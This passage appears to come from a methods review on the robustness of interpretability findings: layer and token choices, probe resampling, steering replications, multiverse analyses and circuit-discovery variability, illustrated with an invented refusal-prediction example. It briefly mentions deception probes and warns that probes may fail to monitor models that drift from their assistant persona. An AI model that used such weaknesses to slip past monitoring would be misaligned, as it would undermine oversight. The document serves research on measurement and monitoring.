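A more defensible rule is to choose each layer by how well it performs a task unrelated to the outcome. Ghosh and Jiang did roughly this for steering. They picked layers at which one direction reliably separated literal from figurative uses of a noun: layer 20 in Llama, 25 in Qwen, 27 in Gemma and 15 in GPT-OSS. These layers are between 62% and 70% of the way through their networks, so choosing by relative depth would have led to similar layers. When the two methods give different layers, the team can report the correlation under both.

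Averaging over all layers removes the need to choose one. Wang and colleagues found that averaging over layers gave about as much alignment with images as the best single layer. For a predictor based on raw activations, the team would first have to put the layers on a common scale, or the later ones would dominate the average. Averaging could also weaken a signal that exists in only a few layers.

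### When the effect of one choice depends on another

Studies that change one choice at a time are good at finding failures. If a predictor works at one layer and clearly fails at another, with the same models, prompts and outcome, the claim that it works at any reasonable layer is false. Both results come from the same cases, so they share much of their sampling error, and comparing them can be more precise than comparing results from two separate studies. The researcher also knows which choice made the difference, unless the change also altered the outcome, as it did in the steering study.

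A series of successful checks shows less, because each result holds only for the values at which the study fixed the other choices. Two choices interact when the effect of one depends on the other. The deception experiment measured an interaction directly. The fixed sentence changed the AUROC by +0.207 under one pooling rule and by −0.192 under the other, an interaction of 0.400. The average of the two effects is close to zero, and a study with only one pooling rule would have found a clear gain or a clear loss, depending on the rule.

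The effect of layer can also depend on token position. Wang and colleagues found that alignment was highest in the late layers for generated tokens but in the intermediate layers for prompt tokens, and they leave the reason open. This complicates the invented comparison, where the colleague read the response average at the same layer as the last prompt token. If the first team chose that layer because it suited the prompt, the fall from 0.78 to 0.35 might come from reading the response at an unsuitable layer.

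Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the original comparison used layer 12 and that the team also tried layer 18:

| Tokens read | Layer 12 | Layer 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| Response average | 0.35 | 0.74 |

A team that started from a correlation of 0.78 and changed one choice at a time would see it fall to 0.45 with a different layer and to 0.35 with different tokens. Changing both gives a correlation of 0.74, though it would be about 0.02 if the two losses added up. Without testing that combination, the team would conclude that the predictor works only at the end of the prompt, when it works in both places at different layers.

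In the full invented example, changing one choice at a time from a single starting recipe covers 27 of the 96 recipes: the starting recipe, 23 that use a different layer, and 3 that use a different token rule. The other 69 differ from the starting recipe in both layer and token rule, so only a full grid of layers and token rules would include them.

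## Studies that change the probe set or the models

A predictor depends on the prompts used to compute it, and its correlation with behaviour depends on which models are in the panel. Changing the prompts or models while keeping the extraction point fixed can show whether a result still holds with different ones.

### Drawing the probe set again

A team can replace its probe set with a fresh sample of the same kind of prompt, such as new harmful and harmless requests from the same source. This tests how much the result depends on which prompts happened to be sampled. The team can also use a different kind of prompt, such as requests in another language, to test whether the result generalizes.

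The invented team can approximate a fresh sample by resampling the requests it already has:

1. Draw a probe set of the original size from the existing requests, with replacement. If the requests come in matched pairs or as variants of a template, draw whole pairs or whole templates.
2. Refit the probe on this set in each of the 12 models and recompute the predictor, using the same draw for every model.
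3. Correlate the 12 new predictor values with the 12 original refusal scores.
4. Repeat 1,000 times and look at the spread of the correlations.

Every model should get the same resampled requests because all the models received the same requests in the original study. If one odd request raises every model's predictor by the same amount, the correlation doesn't change. If each model were resampled separately, that request would affect some models and not others, so the correlations would vary too much. If the team fits the probe on some requests and scores it on others, it should split them before resampling, or copies of one request could end up in both the fitting and scoring sets.

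The resampled correlations will tend to fall below 0.78, because each draw adds a second dose of sampling noise to a predictor that already contains one. Suppose this noise is a share u of the predictor's variance across models and is unrelated to refusal. Then approximately

r_resampled = r/√(1 + u)

If u = 0.2, the resampled correlations would centre on 0.78/√1.2 = 0.71. This drop from 0.78 would not mean that the test had failed, and the team can use it to estimate u.

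The spread also helps interpret the correlation from a different kind of prompt. If most resampled correlations lie between 0.60 and 0.80 and requests in another language give 0.40 (invented numbers), the choice of individual requests probably doesn't explain the gap. The spread doesn't include uncertainty about other models, because only the prompts are resampled.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, resampled prompts within one model, Llama 2-7B-Chat. The thesis covers 36 behaviours, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. Each behaviour has its own multiple-choice questions, with one answer that fits the behaviour and one that doesn't. Braun averaged the difference between the activations for the two answers to get a steering vector, then compared vectors from random subsets of questions with the vector from 500 questions.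 For most behaviours, vectors from 150 questions had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the 500-question vector.

Two separate samples of 150 questions would agree less well than a subset of 150 agrees with the full set of 500, because the full set includes the subset. Suppose each question's activation difference is the true direction plus independent noise, and V is the noise's average squared length divided by that of the true direction. The expected cosine is about √[(1 + V/500)/(1 + V/150)] between a subset and the full set, but about 1/(1 + V/150) between two separate samples. If the cosine between a subset and the full set is 0.95, V is about 24, and the expected cosine between two separate samples is about 0.86.

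Probe sets often have more than one source of variation. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) combined 5 pairs of contrasting instructions with 100 questions for each concept, giving 500 activation differences. They treat disagreement between the instruction pairs as noise that better construction can remove. For some concepts, the direction also changed systematically from question to question, which they call high granularity. Concepts with higher granularity tended to need more attempts to steer well (r = 0.44) and to reach a lower best result (r = −0.46).

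A team with such a probe set should resample instructions and questions separately, because treating the 500 differences as independent would hide that the set contains only 5 instruction wordings.

### Seven ways to prompt for the same behaviour

Braun also measured how well directional agreement predicts steering success. Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between the individual activation differences and the steering vector they produce. Across the 36 behaviours, higher agreement went with larger steering effects and with fewer questions on which steering backfired. These rank correlations were significant, but with 36 behaviours a coefficient of only about 0.33 is enough for significance.

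Braun built vectors from seven prompt types to test whether the steering results depended on the training prompts. The prompt types used different combinations of an explicit instruction, five worked examples and an answer already filled in. Braun always used layer 13 and kept the format of the test questions the same.

Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities between prompt types from 0.07 to 0.86. Some of this difference arose because Braun read the activations at the answer token when the prompt included an answer and at the last prompt token when it didn't. But even among the four prompt types with an answer, similarities were as low as 0.25, so the wording and examples mattered too.

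Despite these differences, no prompt type was clearly best. Behaviours that steered well under one type usually steered well under the others, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of types. Agreement was much weaker for single questions, and some correlations were negative. The results therefore support claims about which behaviours are easy to steer, but not about which questions will respond.

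Adding instructions or examples to the prompts made the activation differences agree more in direction but didn't improve steering. One likely reason is that every positive prompt for a behaviour then contains the same added text, which pushes all the differences in a common direction. Directional agreement can therefore predict which behaviours steer well within one prompt type, but comparing its values across prompt types can be misleading.

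The hypothetical team could run into this problem if its panel includes both chat models and base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions. It might prompt the chat models with instructions and the base models with worked examples. The predictor would then differ between the two groups partly because of the prompts. If the groups also differ in refusal, the difference in prompts alone could produce a correlation between the predictor and refusal.

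### Trait directions under other personas

Researchers usually extract the direction for a trait such as assertiveness while the model is acting as its default assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracted these directions again after prompting the model to adopt other personas. The direction for the same trait differed between personas, in ways that were consistent across traits and personas. These differences also corresponded to differences in how steering changed behaviour and how well probes worked.

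That last finding matters most for a predictor. Braun's vectors show that a change of direction can be harmless, but here performance changed too. The paper warns that probes and steering vectors may get worse as a model moves away from its assistant persona, which is when monitoring matters most.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* reports a more encouraging result. It trained probes on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B to predict which of two tasks the model would choose, and found a direction that tracked the model's preferences as they shifted across a range of prompts and situations.

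The two findings are compatible because they come from different tests. In the first, researchers refitted the direction under each persona and compared the results. In the second, they checked whether readings along one direction changed with the model's choices. The best direction for a trait could rotate between personas while the original direction still gave useful readings.

The invented team could run one test by refitting its probe on requests with a persona, and the other by applying the original probe to those requests. If only the refitted predictor correlated with refusal, the relevant direction would probably have changed. The team should keep the original refusal scores as the outcome in both tests, because measuring refusal under the persona would change the outcome along with the probe set.

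### When the text shapes a finding about layers

A result can pass a resampling test and appear in several models but still depend on an unnoticed feature of the text. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case in a common test of which layers matter for a task.

The test disturbs either the first or the last third of a model's layers and measures the damage, meaning the drop in prediction accuracy. Li and colleagues compared worked solutions to school maths problems with Wikipedia articles. They blended each layer's output slightly toward its average and scored the model on predicting the token three places ahead. Their measure is

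(early damage on maths − early damage on articles) − (late damage on maths − late damage on articles)

The value was positive in all five models tested, which suggests that early layers are especially important for maths. Li and colleagues then broke the result down for three of the models by the type of token being predicted.

| Model | All tokens | Whitespace only | Whitespace excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
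| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.025 | +0.518 | −0.025 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.043 | +0.822 | −0.033 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +0.042 | +0.716 | −0.013 |

The result reverses in every model when whitespace tokens are excluded. For Qwen, whitespace made up only about 8% of the tokens in the maths text, but the effect on those tokens was large enough to decide the sign of the total. When both texts are weighted by the maths text's token mixture, whitespace contributes 0.081 × 0.518 = 0.042 and everything else contributes about −0.021. With the Wikipedia text's mixture, which is only 2.5% whitespace, the total is −0.012.

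Disturbing the late layers led the models to predict a single space at 70% to 91% of positions in the maths text, whatever the correct token was, so the effect on whitespace had little to do with maths. This raised accuracy on whitespace from about 2% to between 79% and 95%, so the late damage on maths was negative for these tokens, and subtracting it made the measure positive.

Breaking the result down by token type and recalculating it with the same mixture of types for both texts exposed the problem. Resampling would not have exposed it, because when Li and colleagues resampled the text sequences, the 95% interval for Qwen's overall value was 0.021 to 0.029, well above zero. Adding models did not help either, because the maths text contained more whitespace under every tokenizer.

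The invented predictor could have a similar flaw. If most harmful requests in the probe set end with a question mark and most harmless ones with a full stop, a probe at the end of the prompt could detect punctuation in all 12 models. The team could check by matching the endings or by computing the predictor separately for each kind of ending.

### Five models tested on the same concepts

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, repeated a correlation in five models and got strong results. The predictor was how often the logit lens, applied to activations at an earlier layer, gave the correct next word for a concept, such as whether a country is in Europe or Asia. The outcome was how much steering could raise the probability of a chosen answer.

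Each data point is a concept, and the predictor and outcome are each taken at their highest value across layers. Many concepts had a predictor close to zero and almost no response to steering, which raises the correlation. Billa therefore also calculated the correlation using only concepts with a logit-lens accuracy above 0.1. The table gives rank correlations, with the number of concepts in brackets.

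| Model | All controlled concepts | Accuracy above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.86 (23) | 0.50 (9) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.86 (24) | 0.52 (12) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.86 (23) | 0.93 (10) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 (23) | 0.86 (13) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 (23) | 0.84 (14) |

In Pythia and Gemma, much of the correlation comes from the difference between concepts that respond to steering and those that don't. The predictor may be less useful for ranking the concepts that do respond, although the samples are too small to be sure. With 9 concepts, a rank correlation of 0.50 has a 95% interval from about −0.27 to 0.88.

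The results also depend on the set of concepts. In an earlier, more varied set, the correlation was 0.18 (p = 0.54). Those concepts differed in number of possible answers and prompt format, and Billa argues that these differences hid the relationship. The controlled set has two possible answers per concept, similar numbers of examples and consistent prompts. This is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of the internal representation, but a practitioner's concepts may be more like the varied set.

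Billa also found that the predictor carries over between models. Accuracy in Gemma predicted steering success in Llama with a correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.91 for Llama's own accuracy. Across all model pairs tested, the correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.88. This is useful for screening concepts on a small, cheap model.

But it also means the five results are far from independent. If Gemma's activations predict steering in Llama almost as well as Llama's own do, the predictor may mostly reflect how easy each concept is for any language model. In that case, running the test on more models just measures the same two dozen concepts again. Testing a claim like the invented team's requires comparing models on the same concept, to see whether those with higher accuracy are also easier to steer.

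### Failures on new models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. The original studies had used only a few models. One method, DoLa, contrasts predictions from earlier and later layers to make answers more factual. The other two, function vectors and task vectors, represent a task as a vector extracted from worked examples. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse.

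Small studies can easily miss this kind of variation. A method that helps half of all models will help all three models in one out of eight three-model studies, and researchers are more likely to publish those studies. Da Silva and colleagues conclude that the assumptions behind the methods are flawed. The failures are stronger evidence for this if the search in each model covered its useful layers and steering strengths. Robertson and colleagues make the same point about evaluations that use one layer and strength for every concept, since a poor result could mean either that the direction is weak or that a different layer or strength would have worked.

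Two informal replications from 2026 failed after their authors had tried several settings. Anthropic had proposed the Jacobian lens as an improvement on the logit lens, and one replication compared the two on GPT-2. The researcher measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next-word prediction on 60 new prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium.

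The researcher wrote a new implementation and fitted the lens on 30 text sequences, then on 150, where the original work had used about 1,000. The researcher also varied a setting called skip_first, corrected for common words and removed small weights from the lens. Changing skip_first improved the lens's average rank at early layers from 8,320 to 408, but the logit lens still performed better everywhere.

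Keeping only the largest 1% of weights improved the Jacobian lens's score, and it won at 7 of 11 layers. But its top predictions across all 60 prompts included only nine different tokens, all generic filler such as commas. As with whitespace in the maths text, the lens scored well by predicting common tokens. The replication is good evidence that the Jacobian lens did worse on GPT-2 under the settings tried, but weak evidence about larger models, especially since the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2.

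The other replication tested introspection. Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 could sometimes detect a concept that researchers had added to the models' activations. At the best layer and strength, the models immediately noticed the change, named the concept and stayed coherent in about 20% of trials. Another researcher ran the test on Llama-3.1-405B and found no such response in 400 trials.

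This researcher followed the original method more closely, reconstructing its prompt and scoring criteria and choosing a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The main test used five strengths, and further tests added three other layers and more closely spaced strengths. But the study covered only two of the original concepts and used a compressed version of the model.

Each combination of concept, strength and prompt version had 20 trials, which was probably enough. A combination with a true success rate of 20% would produce no successes only about 1% of the time. The small number of concepts is a bigger weakness. If one concept in five worked reliably and the others never did, two randomly chosen concepts would both fail 64% of the time.

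The pattern of Llama's failures makes it less likely that they were caused by a badly chosen strength. At low strengths Llama wrote coherent text without mentioning the concept, and at high strengths it named the concept but wrote nonsense. The researcher tried more closely spaced strengths around the point where this changed and found none at which Llama named the concept in coherent text. The researcher tentatively concluded that the ability depends on how Anthropic trains its models, but two concepts are too few to establish this.

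### What a frozen protocol adds

A frozen protocol is a recipe and test that a team fixes in writing before it examines the confirming data. With one, the hypothetical team would run a single test on its new models and would not need to correct for searching over recipes. The protocol also defines what counts as a failure. Without it, the team could find r = 0.20 in the new models, keep trying layers until one gave a stronger correlation, and call the result a replication.

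Few of these studies fixed everything in advance, although the deception-probe experiment in the previous section fixed its token window and comparison before the final test. Li and colleagues came close when they tested a tool that uses only the tokenizer to predict whether two texts will produce the whitespace problem. They chose the texts and the rules for predicting risk before disturbing any layers, and all nine scored results on new pairs of texts fell in the predicted ranges. But they set those ranges after seeing earlier results, so they describe the test as exploratory. The nine results come from only three pairs of texts, each tested in three models.

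A protocol has to specify how to adapt the method to new models, because a layer number that works in one model can fail in another. In a demonstration by Billa, steering at layer 13 of OLMo-2-1B changed answers about London into answers about Paris. Steering at layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B had no effect, but steering at layer 22 worked. OLMo has 16 layers and Gemma has 26, so the two successful layers were at similar relative depths, 81% and 85%.

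Rules for choosing the answer token can fail in the same way. Mistral's tokenizer splits a digit into a space marker and the digit, and Billa's code initially used the marker as the correct answer. After a correction, Mistral answered 64.5% of the arithmetic prompts correctly and showed the same pattern as the other models. Without the correction, the code would have produced a failure unrelated to the claim.

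The protocol can therefore fix either the settings or a rule for choosing them. Billa's rule selects the layer with the highest logit-lens accuracy, which differs between models, and doesn't use the steering results. Fixed settings are a stricter test, but they work best on closely related models, such as checkpoints from one training run. For example, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for traits such as sycophancy remained informative across training checkpoints and after post-training.

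### Why a failure with the old recipe is ambiguous

Suppose the invented team applies its original layer and token rule to 12 new models and finds no significant correlation. The predictor may be unrelated to refusal in those models, the team may have read the activations at the wrong layer or token, or there may be too few models. If the true correlation is 0.50, a test on 12 independent models will fail to detect it about 60% of the time, even with the right layer and token rule.

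The team can partly separate these explanations by checking whether the probe still distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in the new models. If it doesn't, the measurement has failed, and the missing correlation is little evidence against the claim. But passing this check doesn't prove that the layer is right. In Gemma, Billa's trained probes identified the correct class more than 93% of the time at every layer, yet steering at early layers had no effect.

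A better protocol includes two tests from the start, one with the old settings and one with settings chosen by a written rule that does not depend on refusal. If only the second succeeds, the predictor works in the new models but the original layer or token rule does not. If both fail in a panel large enough to detect a plausible correlation, the evidence against the predictor is much stronger. The team should report both results and correct for having run two tests.

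A single new model can show very little about a correlation across models. Suppose refusal rates in the original panel average 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points (invented numbers). For a new model with an average predictor value, the fitted line forecasts a refusal rate of 50%, with a 95% margin of

2.23 × 20 × √[(1 − 0.78²) × 11/10] × √(1 + 1/12) = 30 percentage points

Any refusal rate between 20% and 80% would therefore be consistent with the claim. Without the predictor, the margin would be 46 points.

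## Multiverse analyses that vary many choices at once

Most studies in the last two sections changed one or two measurement choices and kept the others fixed. A multiverse analysis of the invented grid would run all 96 recipes and report every result.

### Crossing the choices

Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues introduced the method in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016). They reanalysed a study that claimed ovulation affects women's voting preferences differently depending on whether they are in a relationship. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, list the options in that reanalysis: five definitions of the fertile days, three ways to estimate the next period, three ways to classify women as single, three rules for excluding women by cycle length, and two for excluding them by how sure they were of their dates. That gives 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 270 combinations.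 Steegen and colleagues removed the inconsistent ones, leaving 210, and concluded that any of these choices could affect whether the result was significant.

The invented team would proceed as follows:

1. List every choice it could have made differently, such as the layer and the token rule.
2. For each choice, write down the options that a competent researcher could defend, with a reason for each.
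3. Cross the options and remove combinations that contradict each other or cannot be computed.
4. Run the same analysis in every remaining cell of the grid, and record the cells that fail.
5. Plot all the results and find out which choices change them most.

Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, recommend writing down the most important combinations of choices before the analysis, because selecting them gives researchers another chance to steer the result. They also treat combinations that fail to compute as findings. Researchers often switch settings when a computation fails and rarely mention it in the published paper.

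The results can be plotted as a specification curve. The upper panel shows the estimates in order of size, and the lower panel has a row for each option, with a mark wherever an estimate used it. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson described the method in *Specification Curve Analysis* (2020), where they applied it to a study that claimed hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. They tested 1,728 combinations of choices and found that the claim depended on decisions such as whether to remove the deadliest storms as outliers. They plotted only 250 of the estimates because a plot of all of them would be almost unreadable.

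### Reading the curve for the invented grid

The invented curve would have 96 points, with 0.78 at the right-hand end. Its smooth shape would be uninformative, because any set of numbers rises smoothly once sorted. If all 96 recipes were independent and unrelated to refusal, a panel of 12 models would typically give a curve from about −0.68 to 0.68. The plot is useful for showing how far 0.78 lies above the middle of the curve, whether the correlations keep the same sign, and whether the high ones share an option in the lower panel.

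Suppose the four token rules are the last prompt token, the prompt average, the last response token and the response average. The table gives invented average correlations for each rule in three blocks of eight layers.

| Token rule | Layers 1–8 | Layers 9–16 | Layers 17–24 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Prompt average | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
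| Last response token | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Response average | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| All rules | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

To find out which choice matters most, the team can divide the variance of the 12 block averages by source. Differences between token rules account for 43%, differences between layer blocks for 40%, and the interaction between the two for the remaining 17%. Fixing either choice alone would therefore leave more than half of the variation.

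These percentages don't show which combinations of choices give high correlations. Linde, Sun and Chan propose a regression tree, which repeatedly splits the grid in two where that best separates high results from low ones. On the invented averages, the first split separates layers 1–8 from the later layers. The second divides only the later layers, separating the last prompt token and the response average from the other two rules. Together the splits account for 82% of the variance and identify a region of the grid where the average correlation is 0.46. The region describes only these 12 models, and some of the differences between cells are noise.

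Simonsohn and colleagues also proposed a test of the whole curve. The team could shuffle the refusal scores as in the max-statistic test, recompute all 96 correlations each time, and compare the real median with the shuffled medians. A low p-value would be evidence against the hypothesis that no recipe is related to refusal. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, point to doubts about whether this hypothesis matches what readers conclude from the curve. In the invented case, a low p-value would support only the claim that the internals correlate with refusal under at least one recipe.

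### Why the share of significant recipes is not a probability

Suppose 12 of the 96 invented recipes give a significant correlation: 9 at the last prompt token, 2 with the response average and 1 with the prompt average. This 12.5% share is not the probability that the claim is true. Rohrer and colleagues call confusing the two the "illusion of probability", a term they take from an earlier survey of multiverse plots.

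The share depends on which options the team happened to list, even though the models stay the same. If the team drops the last response token, the share rises to 12 of 72, or 17%. If the team instead adds averages over the last two, three and four prompt tokens, and each behaves like the last prompt token alone, the share becomes 39 of 168, or 23%.

The recipes also share the same 12 models, so they are not 96 separate pieces of evidence. In the extreme case where all 96 give the same predictor and the true correlation is zero, all 96 would be significant in about 1 panel in 20 and none would be significant in the rest, so a result of 100% would be as likely to arise by chance as a single significant test.

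A low share of significant recipes can be misleading too. With 12 models, a true correlation of 0.50 fails to reach significance more than half the time, so on average fewer than half of the recipes would be significant even if all of them had that correlation.

Rohrer and colleagues discuss another reading, in which every result from a justified cell counts as possible, however rare it is in the grid. This avoids counting cells, but it gives a single bad cell as much influence as any other, and its reliability depends on the decision about which cells to include.

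### A grid of 15,840 ways to find a circuit

Interpretability researchers have begun to run such grids, although the most detailed example here concerns circuits rather than correlations. A circuit is a subset of a network's internal connections, or edges, supposed to produce a particular behaviour. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts using the same tool on the same model would describe its circuit the same way. The motive was the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work.

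The model was GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges in this analysis. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Circuit discovery scores each edge by estimating how much replacing its signal affects the output, then keeps the highest-scoring edges.

Mahale took every option from a published implementation and fixed the analysis plan before the main run. The grid crossed 7 scoring objectives, 4 metrics for judging the circuit, 3 thresholds, 2 prompt formats and 5 random seeds for sampling prompts. It also included 7 methods for replacing an edge's signal. Five of these use altered prompts, which came in 4 kinds, so there were 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 ways to replace the signal. In total, the grid had 7 × 22 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 18,480 specifications.

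One scoring objective crashed in every run, which left 15,840 specifications. In 8,279 of those, no circuit met the threshold, so only 7,561 produced a claim.

Fixed computer code turned each circuit into a statement about where it mostly lies (early, middle or late layers) and how large it is (sparse, moderate or distributed). With N specifications, of which n_c give statement c, the share of pairs that disagree is

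F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

The result was 73.2%, compared with about 89% if nine statements were equally common. The most common statement, from 41% of specifications, was that the circuit is distributed and in the early layers. The next most common, from 28%, was a contradictory account of the same behaviour, that the circuit is sparse and in the late layers.

| What Mahale fixed or removed | Pairs with different statements |
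|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random seed fixed | 73.1% |
| Method of replacing signals fixed | 70.1% |
| Metric fixed | 59.4% |
| Size left out of the statement | 57.3% |
| Size left out, and only circuits of equal size compared | 27.1% |

The metric mattered more than any other single choice, but 59.4% of pairs still disagreed when the metric was fixed. That figure mainly describes one metric, comprehensiveness. The threshold rejected only 0.3% of specifications under comprehensiveness, compared with 78% under another metric, sufficiency, so comprehensiveness accounts for about 77% of the pairs that share a metric.

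Circuit size depended mostly on a different choice. The combination of replacement method and altered prompts explained 79% of the variation in size (on a log scale), while the metric explained less than 1%. A regulator who standardised that combination would have done little to make the statements agree.

### How circuit size reversed a comparison

As a control, Mahale drew random sets of edges with the same sizes as the discovered circuits and turned them into statements with the same code. Across all pairs, the discovered circuits disagreed in 73.2% of cases and the random ones in 67.7%, so discovery seemed to do worse than chance. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the discovered ones disagreed in 27.5% of pairs and the random ones in 42.3%.

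The reversal occurred because a random set of 1,000 or more edges touches every component of the network and so always leads to the same statement. The large random sets therefore agreed perfectly, which lowered the overall disagreement among random sets even though the agreement reflected only their size.

Even the equal-size comparison combines very different results. Discovered circuits were more consistent than random ones up to 200 edges and less consistent from 500 to 2,000. At 5,000 and 10,000 edges, both kinds always gave a single statement. Nearly nine-tenths of the equal-size pairs come from circuits of 10 edges, which disagreed in 45% of pairs, and circuits of 10,000 edges, which never disagreed. The averages of 27.1% and 27.5% are therefore not typical of any size. A circuit of 10,000 edges also includes almost a third of the network, so agreement at that size is not very informative.

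To test whether the circuits were different descriptions of the same mechanism, Mahale checked which examples each circuit got right. Two circuits agreed on about 60% of examples, but this was almost exactly what their accuracies would produce by chance (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.015), so the circuits were not interchangeable.

A harder objection is that some of the circuits barely worked. Their accuracy at choosing between two names rose with size from 51% to 95%, and a third of the claims came from circuits of only 10 edges. If competent analysts would reject a circuit that is right about half the time, the grid overstates how much they would disagree. The grid could also understate disagreement, because it includes only the options that one software library offers and leaves out other defensible ones.

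The study covers one model and one task. Mahale has fixed the plan for testing a second model, Pythia-160m, but had not carried it out when the paper appeared. The narrow confidence intervals, such as 25.5% to 28.6% for the final row of the table, apply to this grid and not to other models.

The 73.2% does not apply to a correlation study, where results vary continuously. If the invented team labelled each recipe "significant" or "not significant", correlations of 0.57 and 0.59 would count as a disagreement. The problem with circuit size also arises here, because correlations in the grid can be computed from different numbers of models. If some recipes fail in half the panel, their correlations come from 6 models, and chance correlations then have a standard deviation of 0.45 instead of 0.30. Those recipes would tend to fall at both ends of the curve. The team should compare recipes on the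 same models and report how many models each recipe lost.

### Separating the choice of method from the choice of data

A multiverse analysis shows how much a result changes with the method, but those differences are hard to judge without knowing how much the result changes when only the data change. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured both kinds of change for circuits. It studied edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate each edge's effect, and a variant called EAP-IG, which averages the gradients over several steps between the original and altered inputs. The study used three tasks and three models (GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B).

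They varied the data by resampling each set of prompts 100 times and repeating the whole discovery process. An earlier version of the paper, which focused on EAP-IG, reports an average overlap of 0.56 between circuits from two resamples. Overlap is the number of edges the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. It was 0.79 with newly generated prompts and 0.80 with paraphrased ones.

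The gap between 0.56 and 0.79 is puzzling, since two resamples should differ about as much as two new sets of the same size. The conditions may have differed in something else, such as the number of prompts. The paraphrasing average also isn't comparable with the others because it leaves out one of the three tasks.

The same version varied the method on fixed data. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, seven settings produced circuits of 10 to 33 edges for a task about choosing a later year. Six of the seven differed from the full model on 19% or 20% of examples, so there was almost no reason to prefer one of them on this measure. Yet the overlap between one of these six and the most representative circuit was only 0.086, meaning that these circuits of 10 and 28 edges shared 3 edges. Because of their different sizes, their overlap could not have exceeded 0.36.

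The hypothetical team can likewise separate sampling noise from the effect of the recipe by resampling the probe set within each recipe. If the correlation at one layer moves between 0.50 and 0.75 across resamples (invented numbers), a difference of 0.10 from the next layer is unremarkable. A specification curve that omits this spread can make sampling noise look like sensitivity to the recipe.

### Which recipes belong in the same grid

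The main dispute about multiverse analysis concerns multiverses whose analyses answer different questions. Rohrer and colleagues argue that a multiverse fails as a tool for inference when its analyses do not share an estimand, the quantity a study is trying to estimate. Different questions can have different answers, so the spread of results does not measure uncertainty about any one of them. Gelman's position is notable because he helped introduce the method.

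In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (2021), Del Giudice and Gangestad sort choices by whether their options are equivalent. Rohrer and colleagues summarise the three types, which apply to the invented grid as follows:

- Type E choices have options that are equivalent for a stated reason. Layers 12 and 13 could qualify if the team has no reason to prefer either.
- Type N choices have options that are known not to be equivalent. Reading the token embeddings at the end of a chat prompt is not a valid alternative to reading a middle layer, because the final marker has the same embedding in every prompt.
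- Type U choices are uncertain. The end of the prompt and the response average may measure the same internal property, or one may reflect the model's reading of the request and the other its own answer.

Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend combining options in a single grid only when they are equivalent, and using separate grids where equivalence is uncertain. In their simulated study of inflammation and depression, about 99% of the analyses in a mechanically generated multiverse were not equivalent for the question.

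Political scientists had a similar argument in 2025. Ganslmeier and Vlandas ran 3.6 billion regressions on four topics and found that even the sign of many well-studied effects depended on the specification. Auspurg replied that many of the regressions were unjustified, for example because they left out a common cause or controlled for a consequence of the variable under study. In her reanalysis of one application, 1,152 of 92,160 specifications met her criteria, and the estimates from those were more stable.

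Ganslmeier and Vlandas answered that researchers disagree about what counts as justified. Leaving out a variable can bias a result, just as including the wrong one can, and a narrow grid of choices may exclude the uncertainty that the analysis is supposed to reveal. Rohrer and colleagues concede part of this. They expect uncertain choices to be common, and warn that researchers could decide which options are equivalent based on the results they prefer.

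Defenders can also point to a method, cited in *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026), that tests both the whole multiverse and individual specifications while correcting for the number of tests. This correction accounts for trying many specifications, but it does not make them comparable if they answer different questions.

Okubo (2026), in *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls*, proposes making the disagreement explicit. Researchers state their rival assumptions about what causes what, work out which analyses are valid under each, and run a separate multiverse for each set. In a study of how much union membership raises wages, one in five specifications in the pooled grid gave a negative estimate, and the result failed a standard robustness criterion. Yet the effect was positive and significant under each of the six causal assumptions that allowed an estimate,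 so pooling had made an unresolved causal question look like a fragile result. A seventh assumption allowed no valid estimate from the data, so this conclusion depends on which assumptions are included.

The invented team faces the same problem if its grid includes correlations with and without a control for model size, because the control is appropriate only if size affects the predictor and refusal separately. Crossing this choice with the 96 recipes would give 192 cells, and half of them would estimate the wrong quantity whether or not size has these separate effects. Two separate curves of 96 cells each would be easier to interpret.

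Splitting the grid does not always remove the disagreement. Okubo divides the variance into a part between groups and a part within them. In the invented table, the correlations average 0.30 for the two prompt rules and 0.20 for the two response rules, but this difference accounts for only 9% of the variance. The other 91% is within the groups, so the team could not attribute the spread to mixing prompts with responses.

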